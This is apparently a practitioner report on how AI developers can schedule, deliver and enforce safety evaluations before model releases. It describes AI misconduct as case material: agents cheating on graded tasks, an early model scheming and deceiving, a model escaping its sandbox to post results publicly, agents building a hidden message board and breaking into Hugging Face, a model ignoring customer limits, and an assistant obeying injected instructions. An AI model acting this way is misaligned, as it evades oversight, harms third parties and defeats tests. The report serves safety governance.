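Outside evaluators can add expertise that a company lacks, but staff have to spend time arranging access, answering questions and protecting confidential information. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, and following shared standards so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate terms for every model.

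#### Automated evaluations

Because the team in the example is so close to its limit, cutting two days from the average test reduces the wait from 32 days to 9. Automation is particularly useful for tests that staff repeat on every version, and it lets them spend more time on results that look odd.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argued that Anthropic's formal tests were falling behind its models' capabilities. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on several tests, so these could no longer show whether it was dangerous, and the company proceeded "on the basis of vibes". He was also concerned that Claude did much of the evaluation. If the model that grades a transcript has the same blind spot as the model that produced it, repeating the test will not reveal the problem.

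GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows why people still need to read some transcripts. A program that counted only completed tasks would have scored the stolen answers as successes. A team can lower the risk by having staff read a random sample as well as the cases the software flags, and by replacing any test on which models now get nearly full marks.

#### Tests scaled to the size of the change

Many releases do not need the full set of tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching outside evaluators' access to the size of the change. For a minor update, evaluators might only send prompts and read the answers. They would also get limited access to the model's internals for a large jump in capability, and full access for a step change.

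METR took a similar approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had concluded that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks, such as a model copying itself and operating beyond human control. So it checked whether the new model was only a small improvement. METR found no important change in the model's architecture, training incentives or ability to act, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. The work took two weeks, compared with three for GPT-5.

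A new model can be riskier or have different safeguards even if it isn't the developer's most capable, and a team that looked only at overall capability would miss these changes. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier, but rated the model's alignment risk as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. It also reported that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, but that Opus 5's safeguards allowed users at every access level to search source code for vulnerabilities.

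The safety team should decide how large a change is, after hearing from the people who made it, because a product manager who wants to launch soon has a strong reason to call it small. A few quick tests of unrelated abilities can help catch mistakes in that decision. If any result changes unexpectedly, the team should do a full review.

Staff can also study some questions separately from model releases. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether a developer's internal AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. These questions concern the company as a whole rather than a particular model. METR carried out risk assessment exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026. Anthropic used a similar approach for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, drawing on its August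 risk report when it raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low. But a periodic review goes out of date if the next model is very different, so the release team still has to check whether the review's conclusions hold.

#### Reserved testing time

A company can reserve a testing slot for each model in advance, along with the staff and computing power it needs. This reduces waiting without adding anyone to the team, but it works only if the launch date can move. A useful rule is to require an agreed minimum number of working days between the team receiving the release candidate and the launch. If training finishes a week late, the launch moves by a week and the team keeps its full testing time.

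Developers also have to stop changing the candidate once testing starts. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the version the company releases. If the developers must make a change, the safety team should decide which tests to repeat and add that time to the schedule.

#### Slower releases

Allowing 12 days between candidates instead of 10 halves the average wait in the example. A slower schedule also helps the teams responsible for safeguards, documentation and monitoring, who may be as overloaded as the testers. But each release may then contain more changes, and users wait longer for improvements, including better safeguards. Slowing the schedule also requires support from senior executives, who answer for revenue and watch what competitors release.

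The best first steps are probably a launch date that can move and a rule for separating large changes from small ones, because a company can introduce both without hiring anyone. It can then automate routine tests and hire for the specialties with the longest queues. For every launch, the team should record which tests it planned, which it finished and why it dropped the rest. If it keeps dropping important tests after these changes, the company is releasing models faster than it can test them and should slow down.

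## Delivering findings while the model can still be changed

A safety team can finish every test and still deliver its results too late for anyone to use them. Lead time is the time between when the team delivers a finding and when developers make the decision that depends on it. Developers with several weeks' lead time can change how they train the model, but if they have only two days, they may be able to change only the filters, the list of customers and the wording of the system card.

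### What can still change at each stage

Suppose testers find that a model working as an agent sometimes uses other people's passwords when it comes across them. The table shows how the developer's options narrow as the launch gets closer.

| When the finding arrives | What is still open | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data and training plan | Add practice tasks that contain stray passwords, and score using them as a failure |
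| During reinforcement learning | Rewards and tasks for the rest of the run | Change the scoring, or go back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared |
| Before internal use | Which employees use the model, with which tools | Keep the model away from systems that store passwords |
| Release candidate | Safeguards, a short extra round of training | Add a monitor that interrupts the model when it tries to log in |
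| Launch decision | Access, launch date, system card | Launch without the agent features, or describe the problem and launch anyway |
| After launch | Patches, withdrawal, the next model | Fix the problem for future users |

A developer can retrain a model the night before launch, but only if a senior executive agrees to miss the planned date. OpenAI accepted such a delay when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a safety team should not count on an executive agreeing to one.

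Some problems are best fixed in training. The system card for Claude Opus 4, quoted on Willison's blog about software and AI, describes an early checkpoint that sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research, probably because its training data included published transcripts from that research. A developer that learns this during training can remove the transcripts or train the model to drop the persona. A developer that learns it at launch could filter the worst replies, but the model would still have learned the persona.

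Other work has to wait, because testers cannot attack a safeguard before engineers build it, and a decision about which customers get access should be based on tests of the model they will use.

### Whether late fixes cost far more

Software engineers often claim that a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. A well-known chart shows the cost rising a hundredfold in large projects before the software reaches its users. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for the claim to Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook and his related work. They looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged when they introduced each defect, when they removed it and how long the fix took.

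They found no consistent or substantial rise. The median design error took 11 minutes to resolve in a design review and 13 minutes in system testing, several stages later. For errors in the requirements (the description of what the software should do), the median rose from 13 minutes to 24, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Only one comparison showed a statistically significant increase, and it was threefold, far less than a hundredfold. Planning errors took 8 minutes to resolve when developers caught them in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, which checks small pieces of code.

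These projects differ from frontier AI development in important ways. All of them used the same management method, which emphasises early reviews and may have removed the errors that would have been hardest to fix later. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. The data end at delivery and don't account for how severe each defect was. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still occur in very large or complex systems, and claim only that nobody should assume it always holds.

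The cost of fixing a model late probably depends on where the fix goes, so a safety team shouldn't tell executives that every late fix costs a hundred times more. Engineers need about as long to add a filter in week two as in week eight, but a habit the model learned in training can take longer to fix if it is found late, because later training builds on it. Suppose the habit appears on day 4 of a 20-day run. If testers notice it on day 6, the developers can return to the day-4 checkpoint and lose 2 days of training. If testers notice it on day 20, the developers lose 16 days and must also repeat the tests. They may be able to train the habit away without going back, which is cheaper, but then they have to check that the model hasn't merely learned to hide it.

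This suggests testing early for problems that only training can fix, and later for those that a filter handles well. AI developers do not appear to have published figures on the size of the saving.

### Working ahead of the developers

Agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles, creates the same timing problem for anyone whose work takes longer than a cycle. User researchers often respond by working one cycle ahead. While programmers build this month's features, the researchers interview people about next month's, so their findings arrive before the programmers start on those features. The evidence for this practice is mainly the experience of people who use it.

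Security and reliability work at Facebook provides firmer numbers. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes Infer, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. At first, Infer checked the whole Android app every night, and its makers assigned 20 to 30 of the problems it found to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The makers then had Infer comment on each change while its developer was discussing it with colleagues, before it became part of the app. Developers then fixed more than 70% of the problems, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same.

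Facebook's developers explained that a report about old code forced them to drop their current task and recall another, and that the problem often had little to do with their work. A comment during review instead reached the person who had just written the code, while it was still fresh in their mind.

The comparison overstates the effect of timing alone, because the nightly list covered the whole app while the comments normally covered only problems introduced by the latest change. Developers may be more willing to fix mistakes they have just made. But both explanations apply to model training. A researcher can use a finding about the current checkpoint when she chooses the next day's rewards, but three weeks later she may be working on another model.

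Working ahead can also mean delivering a less complete result. Another Facebook team was building a tool to prove that programs were free of a certain kind of error, and planned to launch it in a year. Engineers who were about to restructure the Android app needed help sooner, so the team gave up on complete proof and built a faster tool that caught many of the errors while the engineers were still making the change. A safety team could similarly send a rough result from 50 test runs during training and follow it with the full study.

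### Early versions and the release candidate

The drawback of early testing is that the company will release a different model. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to assess an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage, partly to catch what its own staff might have missed. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying the snapshot. The warning came early enough for Anthropic to act on it, but a commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for not hiring Apollo again to test the final version. Apollo's advice applied to a snapshot that customers never used, and its test could not show how much of the problem remained in the released model.

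*Notes on Claude 4 system card* objects that an obvious flaw can hide others. If an early version obeys almost any instruction, testers may blame its bad behaviour on obedience when some of it has another cause. After developers fix the obedience, the other problem may remain, and nobody will have looked for it.

Early results can also make later tests less informative. If researchers train a model until it passes a particular test, a good score on that test is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* has an appendix on how early alignment evaluations influenced training, which helps readers interpret the final scores. A safety team can also keep some tests from the researchers and out of training until the release candidate is ready.

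It makes sense to test twice, once early to find out what developers should change, and again on the release candidate to check whether the changes worked and whether anything new has appeared.

The repeat also needs a rule for changes that developers make after it has started. The rule could depend on which part of the product has changed:

- If the model's weights change, the team repeats a short core set of tests and every test that an earlier version failed. If any result moves by more than chance would explain, it repeats the full set.
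- If the instructions or software around the model change, the team repeats the tests in which the model uses tools.
- If a filter or monitor changes, the red team attacks it again.
- If more people will get access, the team checks whether its assumptions about users still hold.

The software around a model deserves its own rule because it can greatly change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A team that checked only for changes to the weights would have missed this difference.

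The rule should also apply to updates to released models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* includes alignment tests and biological, autonomy and cyber evaluations of Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4.

### An eight-week calendar

The calendar below is for a hypothetical developer updating its coding agent. Training a new model from scratch would take longer, but the steps could follow the same order.

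| Date in 2027 | Developers | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 11 January | Propose the data and training plan | Reviews the plan and sets pass marks |
| Mon 18 January | Start reinforcement learning | Confirms beforehand that agents cannot leave the training environment; starts monitoring |
| Wed 27 January | Save the first checkpoint | Runs two days of quick tests and reports on Friday 29 January |
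| Mon 8 February | Save the second checkpoint | Tests it for internal use and makes a recommendation on Wednesday |
| Thu 11 February | Give 30 employees restricted access | Reads the monitored sessions and passes on problems |
| Wed 17 February | Finish training and stop changing the release candidate | Starts the full repeat, including the tests it kept back |
| Mon 1 March | Adjust safeguards | Delivers results and a recommendation |
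| Wed 3 March | Executives decide on the launch | Records the decision and the reasons |
| Fri 5 March | Launch | Monitors outside use |

In the January tests, the agent deletes other users' files to free disk space in 6 of 300 runs. The researchers hear about it on 29 January, with 19 days of training left, and change the scoring on Monday. In February the release candidate deletes no files in 300 runs. If the true rate were still 2%, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time (0.98^300), so the model has almost certainly improved. But a model that deleted files in 1% of runs would still delete none in 300 runs about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the team also recommends a monitor for file deletions.

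On 23 February the product manager asks for a little more training to make the agent's replies shorter. The new version arrives two days later with different weights, so the team must repeat the core tests and the file-deletion test. This takes three working days, and the launch moves from 5 March to 10 March. The manager can still have the shorter replies, but she now knows they would delay the launch and may decide to save them for the next update.

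Outside testers could start on the second checkpoint and switch to the release candidate on 17 February. This would give them time to build their tests before the release candidate arrived, but less than three weeks to test it. One member of the safety team should also spend part of late February on the plan for the next model, because that model's training may begin before this one launches.

### When a release gate comes too late

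A gate at public release cannot prevent harm during training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI explained that it had temporarily withdrawn a model from internal use. The model could work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked entrants to submit them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when their restricted environment blocked them, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

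The pause came before OpenAI released the model, so the company could still change the training as well as the safeguards. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and training to correct this kept the model aligned for longer. It also replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. However, a replay does not always provoke the same behaviour, and no outsider checked the result.

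The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows what can happen when warnings do not lead to a pause. In May 2026 OpenAI was training a research model that it never intended to release. On 12 May an agent that was supposed to work alone left a message for other agents in a shared software store, which agents later used as a message board. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed such messages in late May, along with forbidden internet access.

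On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the software store. Security staff rebuilt it and cyber evaluations resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

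OpenAI's agents set up a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

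In late May, when the observation was made, OpenAI could still have changed the training. The break-in was more than six weeks away. OpenAI's later analysis found that during a training run that contributed to the model, agents had increasingly tried to cheat by probing their surroundings, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the obvious remaining option was to stop the evaluation. After 11 July, OpenAI could only limit the damage. A gate at public release would have made no difference, because the model would never have reached it.

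The warnings that mattered are easier to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so the on-call staff's decision may have looked reasonable at the time. All the evidence about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but that is an estimate for a system it improved after the attack.

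A developer therefore needs decision points before the first training run with tools, before tests with reduced safeguards, and before internal deployment. At each one, somebody should check what the model can reach, who is watching it and who can stop it. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their written reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations. It is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run or approve a restart.

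A developer can match the level of review to a model's abilities and access, whether or not it plans to release the model. A small model with no tools might need only a standard form, while a capable agent with network access needs a proper review. This limits the burden on researchers, who may object that they start too many experiments to review each one.

The safety tests need checking too. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Before starting the run, testers could have removed the impossible tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to report that they were stuck.

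Pausing work on a model can also halt the safety work that has to be done before the pause can end. Help Net Security reported that while much of the work on Astra was on hold, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment jobs to more secure systems. Other developers could prepare a secure environment for that work before any pause.

### Telling testers what happened to their findings

Testers also need developers to reply to their reports. Otherwise, testers cannot tell whether the developers fixed a problem, rejected the evidence or never opened the report, and do not know what to test again.

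The Facebook team measures this with an action rate, the share of reports that lead someone to act. For its security tool, Zoncolan, acting can mean changing the code or creating a task for a product engineer, and the rate was above 80%. The team also counts missed bugs, which are problems the tool didn't report but that were found through security reviews, outside researchers or incidents. Both numbers help the team improve its tests. A low action rate may mean reports are late, unclear or about things nobody can change, and a missed bug points to a gap in testing. Google also tracks how well its code-checking tools perform.

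An AI developer should be careful with an action rate, because testers can raise it by reporting only problems that are easy to fix. Giving each serious finding a named owner and a reply date is more useful. The owner should say whether the developer will change the training, add a safeguard, accept the risk or dispute the finding, and why. After a change, the owner should also tell the tester which version contains it so she can rerun the test.

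The owner may have to reply to a finding before anyone knows the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace an agent's misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether the planned remedy would reliably address the cause. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. Inside a company, the owner could similarly send a short answer within two working days and explain the cause later.

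Other teams should be able to see the record. At OpenAI, the people who responded to the July outage needed to know what their colleagues had seen in May, and they might have learned it from a searchable list of open findings.

In the invented calendar, the tester who reports the file deletions on Friday 29 January should have a reply by Tuesday 2 February. If she hears nothing, she can take the matter to a more senior manager that afternoon, with 15 days of training left.

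## Getting product teams to act without formal authority

The owner of a finding may reply on time and still refuse to change anything. A safety team that owns no product then has to persuade the people who do. Most research on how teams do this concerns responsible AI teams. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers or product managers, half of them at social media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to businesses. Their work included measuring harms, red-teaming and advising product teams on fixes.

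### Finding a product to work on

One interviewee's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to look for products to work on. No rules required product teams to share their plans, so ethics staff relied on personal contacts to find out what was coming. A researcher who joined a new team early on spent much of their time building these relationships, and used what they called "folk knowledge" to work out which systems the team could usefully audit. Others ran workshops to make their teams better known, and some of these workshops led to good collaborations.

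All this takes time away from finding and fixing problems. If a safety team spends an hour a week with each of 20 product teams, that takes half of one person's working week.

An applied scientist described working closely with several product teams, joining each at a different stage of development and with different access and resources. One product team did not give testers access to a version that matched what customers would use, so the testers had to write their own scripts to collect the product's outputs. The teams that agreed to collaborate were often those whose members already cared about ethics and had time to spare. A risky product could therefore get less attention than a safer one if its manager was less interested in collaborating.

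Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurements rarely disrupt anyone's plans. One team got a fairness measure added to the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but could not make anyone act on a bad score. Another interviewee recalled being told three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

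Some interviewees did not want the final say. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should still decide, because they also had to consider cost and the benefits to users.

### Conflicts over features and deadlines

Before one generative AI product launched, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team saw this ability as an exciting selling point and refused to reduce it, though it accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. This may have been a reasonable compromise, but the product team decided which parts were negotiable.

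Deadlines caused similar conflicts. Product teams usually set goals two weeks to three months ahead, while ethics teams needed longer to anticipate problems and prepare for them. Product managers could keep postponing a fix that was not among their own goals. Some companies kept release dates secret even from the staff who were supposed to plan reviews.

Some ethics teams spread fixes over several releases, which made agreement easier but let the first version launch with known problems. One interviewee found that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, so the interviewee concentrated on fixes that were still possible then instead of recommending larger changes such as collecting new data. Quick fixes can also cause problems, as when one company introduced a blocklist across its systems before public demonstrations of its leading products and the blocklist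 broke other systems.

### Arguments that persuade product teams

Regulation was the most effective argument. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer says the law requires a change, that overrides any disagreement from executives. Some companies had teams working on legally required documentation or on fairness in advertising. A legal requirement makes a risk concrete because executives can see who might punish the company and how, whereas they may dismiss a tester's prediction of harm as hypothetical.

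Ethics staff also presented their work as a way to improve the product. A chatbot that invents facts or insults customers is hard to sell, so product managers have a commercial reason to fix it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes the same tactic, based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on responsible AI. One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

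A crisis could give ethics staff unusual freedom to change a model. During elections or public unrest, or after bad publicity, product teams accepted changes they might otherwise have resisted. One engineer's emergency work on sensitive content grew into a broader project after the crisis. But a team cannot plan its work around crises, and people may already have been harmed by the time one occurs.

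Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Work that helps with compliance or product quality goes ahead, while work on other concerns tends to stall. One product manager saw "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if skipping it posed no legal risk in the near or medium term and doing it seriously hurt the product's results.

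Suppose testers find that a chatbot sometimes reveals one customer's address to another and keeps users talking after they say they need to sleep. The company's lawyers will insist on fixing the first problem within days. If no law covers the second, a manager whose targets include time spent with the chatbot has a reason to leave it alone. The testers could argue that tired users will eventually abandon the product, but they would need evidence. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that depended on user engagement. His job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring harm than by reducing engagement, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

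These arguments also changed what the ethics teams worked on. Some teams shifted towards compliance and could then do little on explainability (helping people understand why a system produced a result). An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main goals. Staff also narrowed their requests when they expected a refusal, so a list of accepted requests would not show what they had given up.

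The interviews are better evidence of which requests succeeded than of why. Many interviewees said they knew little about how product teams made decisions, and a manager who blamed a deadline may have had other reasons for refusing.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's official structure and what it actually does. Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, staff ignore the policy, as when the rules require a fairness review for every product but teams launch without one. In the second, staff follow the policy but it does little to achieve its purpose, as when every team completes the review, files the report and launches the product unchanged. The second form is harder for outsiders to detect because the paperwork is complete. It is also more likely when results are hard to measure, as prevented harm usually is.

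The ethics workers described most product staff as friendly and willing to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and launches took priority. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when following it would mean rushing to meet the deadline.

Managers may also believe the existing process works. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company already reviewed launches and because ethical problems "rarely surface". Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. This is only one interview, but it suggests why a safety team should not wait for product managers to ask for help.

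Frequent reorganisations make informal influence harder to keep. The former intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. A reorganisation can also break up relationships that an ethics worker has spent months building. At a company that reorganises as often as OpenAI, safety staff would probably lose relationships with colleagues in research and product in the same way.

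Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The study may therefore have missed some of the worst conflicts, as well as companies where the process worked well.

### From volunteers to formal reviews

Responsible AI work was much less organised a few years earlier. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and more than half worked on it alone. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, discovered a problem. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models about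 to go into use.

A few organisations had begun to review products before anyone complained. Most interviewees hoped such reviews would eventually become compulsory before new features were released, and some companies have since made them so. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found no new studies that qualified. They recorded each paper's methods and findings, then grouped the findings into themes.

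Studies up to 2022 often described improvised work by individual advocates. From 2023 onwards, more studies described specialist jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. Some teams had started to look for bias while still deciding what problem a model should solve.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. This total covers the whole period, so it does not show whether the problem has become less common. But some of the most recent studies still report it, which suggests companies have added roles and reviews faster than they changed their priorities.

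The review is a good guide to what practitioners say but a weaker guide to what makes companies change, because interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies and only two papers included controlled experiments. About 80% of the papers had participants from the United States and only nine had participants from Asia, so the findings may not apply to Chinese developers. All the reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

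### A procedure for getting a change made

The findings suggest five steps, although nobody has tested them together. Suppose a safety team finds that an email assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages and forwards private files to strangers. The assistant belongs to another team and is due to launch in five weeks.

#### Join an existing launch review

A safety team can add its checks to a process that product teams already have to follow. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* calls this tactic "piggybacking". For example, if a company already requires a security review before launch, the safety team can ask to add a test for hidden instructions to that review. It then doesn't have to persuade the product team to attend another meeting, and the launch cannot go ahead until someone has looked at the result.

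That 2023 paper describes a data scientist who had struggled to get checklists about racial bias into product teams' daily work. Adding fairness questions to compulsory privacy procedures was easier, because colleagues already accepted that privacy mattered.

This arrangement makes the safety team depend on the team that runs the review, which may shorten or drop the test when it is busy. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted senior leaders to provide more resources. A launch review also comes late, so the safety team should ask to see product plans as well.

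A safety team can instead set up its own review. Ahlawat and colleagues describe reviews that were optional at first, with staff "banging on virtual doors" to find participants, and later became compulsory with support from leaders. Starting with optional reviews gave everyone time to adjust, but product teams could skip them until they became compulsory.

#### Agree the terms of engagement

Before testing starts, the two teams write a page setting out which version the testers will get and when, and how quickly the product team will reply. They also agree which results will go to a senior manager. In the example, that could be any result in which the assistant sends a private file to a stranger. Teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study tried working agreements, named contacts and shared performance targets to make collaboration more consistent.

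Negotiating the page takes time, and the product team may ask for a narrower test in return for cooperating. Both teams may also be tempted to choose a shared target that is easy to meet. Managers on both sides should sign the agreement so that it is more likely to survive a reorganisation.

#### Bring a usable fix

When a safety team sends a memo asking a product team to "improve robustness," the product team still has to do most of the work. Suppose the safety team instead writes a check that prompts the user to confirm before the assistant sends a file to a new address. The check stops 188 of 200 simulated attacks and interrupts 3% of ordinary tasks. The product manager can now weigh the added protection against the interruptions, and her engineers can install the check that week.

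Supplying fixes requires engineers on the safety team, which Ahlawat and colleagues recommend. Deng and colleagues also report many calls for tools that fit into developers' existing work. But the safety team may have to maintain every fix it supplies, and product staff may start to treat safety as somebody else's job. A quick fix can also hide the underlying problem. The assistant still obeys hidden instructions, so the team should separately ask for this to be corrected in the next round of training.

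#### Name an owner

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that some product managers, usually at larger organisations, did little about responsible AI because they thought other teams were handling it. One trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. To avoid this, the safety team asks for one named person with the power to make the change. *AI LEGO* (2025) cites earlier work on fairness checklists that combines individual ownership with a designated approver. For the email assistant, the product lead could own the fix and the head of security could approve it.

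An approver adds a step and may delay the launch. A named owner may become defensive if colleagues treat the role as an admission of fault, and others may stop looking for related problems once someone else is responsible.

#### Record the answer

The owner replies in writing. Suppose she accepts the confirmation step but refuses to turn off file sharing because customers have asked for it. The safety team then knows which request she accepted and which refusal it may want to escalate. After launch, the team should check that the confirmation step is in the product and still works.

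People may answer cautiously in writing, especially if they worry a court might read their answers later. The record can also become another form to complete, which is the second kind of decoupling. A few sentences about each serious finding are more useful than a long report on every minor one.

The team also has to choose its arguments carefully. Deng and colleagues report that explainability work gained support when customers visibly asked for it, so a request from a large customer may help more than a general claim about reputation. They also warn that relying on profit can turn responsible AI into a branding exercise. If the team always argues that safety improves the product, it will have little basis for defending a necessary safeguard that makes the product worse.

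### How far this applies to frontier safety teams

The research offers little direct evidence about frontier developers. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed did not focus on generative AI, and their review calls for research at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may create different problems.

Frontier safety teams often have a more formal role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for how well it defines go/no-go decisions. An evaluator at OpenAI who finds that a model gives dangerous biological advice has an official route to the people deciding on the launch through the Safety Advisory Group, and doesn't have to rely on a sympathetic product manager.

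That route covers only some risks. The testers who had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update were in much the same position as the responsible AI staff in these studies.

The product quality argument works for only some frontier risks. Customers would notice if an agent ignored the limits they set, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, so fixing this also improves the product. But very few customers want help with a biological weapon, and a safeguard against it may interrupt legitimate research. Ahlawat and colleagues found that work on problems affecting few users was hard to justify on quality grounds. Safety teams working on rare but catastrophic misuse therefore need formal rules or legal requirements more than responsible AI teams do.

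Frontier teams may also find it easier to maintain relationships, because a developer has fewer major models than a large technology company has products. But even a safety team that can block a release may need researchers to retrain the model and product engineers to change the software around it, so agreed terms, usable fixes and named owners are still useful.

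## Keeping safety staff motivated and giving them credit

Safety staff have to test, report and persuade for launch after launch, and their successes often have no visible result. Some stop trying, and others move to work that gets more attention. A developer can respond with money and praise, and also by changing the job.

### How the design of a job affects motivation

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, argued that people motivate themselves when they learn that they have personally done well at something they care about. Their job characteristics model lists five features of a job that make this more likely:

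- Skill variety is the range of skills the job uses.
- Task identity is how far someone completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome.
- Task significance is how much the job affects other people's lives or work.
- Autonomy is the freedom to decide when and how to do the work.
- Feedback is how directly and clearly the work itself shows someone how well they are doing it.

Work feels more meaningful when people use a variety of skills, complete a whole piece of work, and affect other people's lives. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results of their work, and feedback lets them know what those results were. Hackman and Oldham thought people who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes were much more likely to find their work meaningful than people who fill boxes with paper clips, even if the jobs need similar skill.

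The model combines the five ratings into a motivating potential score:

score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each feature is rated from 1 to 7, and the score ranges from 1 to 343. Because the score is a product, a job with very little autonomy or feedback scores low however meaningful it is.

Suppose an engineer builds a search feature for a chatbot. She decides how to build it and can see customers using it within days. Her colleague tests release candidates for biological risk at the last gate before launch. His work needs more skills and matters more, but he sees only one stage of the model's development. The launch calendar determines when he works, and he rarely learns what happened to his findings.

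| | Feature developer | Evaluator at the last gate | Evaluator with better feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Task identity | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Task significance | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Feedback | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Motivating potential score | 160 | 32 | 80 |
| Simple sum of the ratings | 27 | 21 | 24 |

In Hackman and Oldham's model, the two jobs are equally meaningful, since variety, identity and significance average 5.33 in both. The evaluator's score is a fifth of the developer's only because he has less autonomy and feedback. Raising his feedback from 2 to 5 would lift his score to 80 without giving him more autonomy. A written reply to each finding would help, but it wouldn't raise his score, because they counted only feedback that comes from doing the work. He would get that kind of feedback by rerunning his test on the corrected AI model and seeing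 that the failure is gone.

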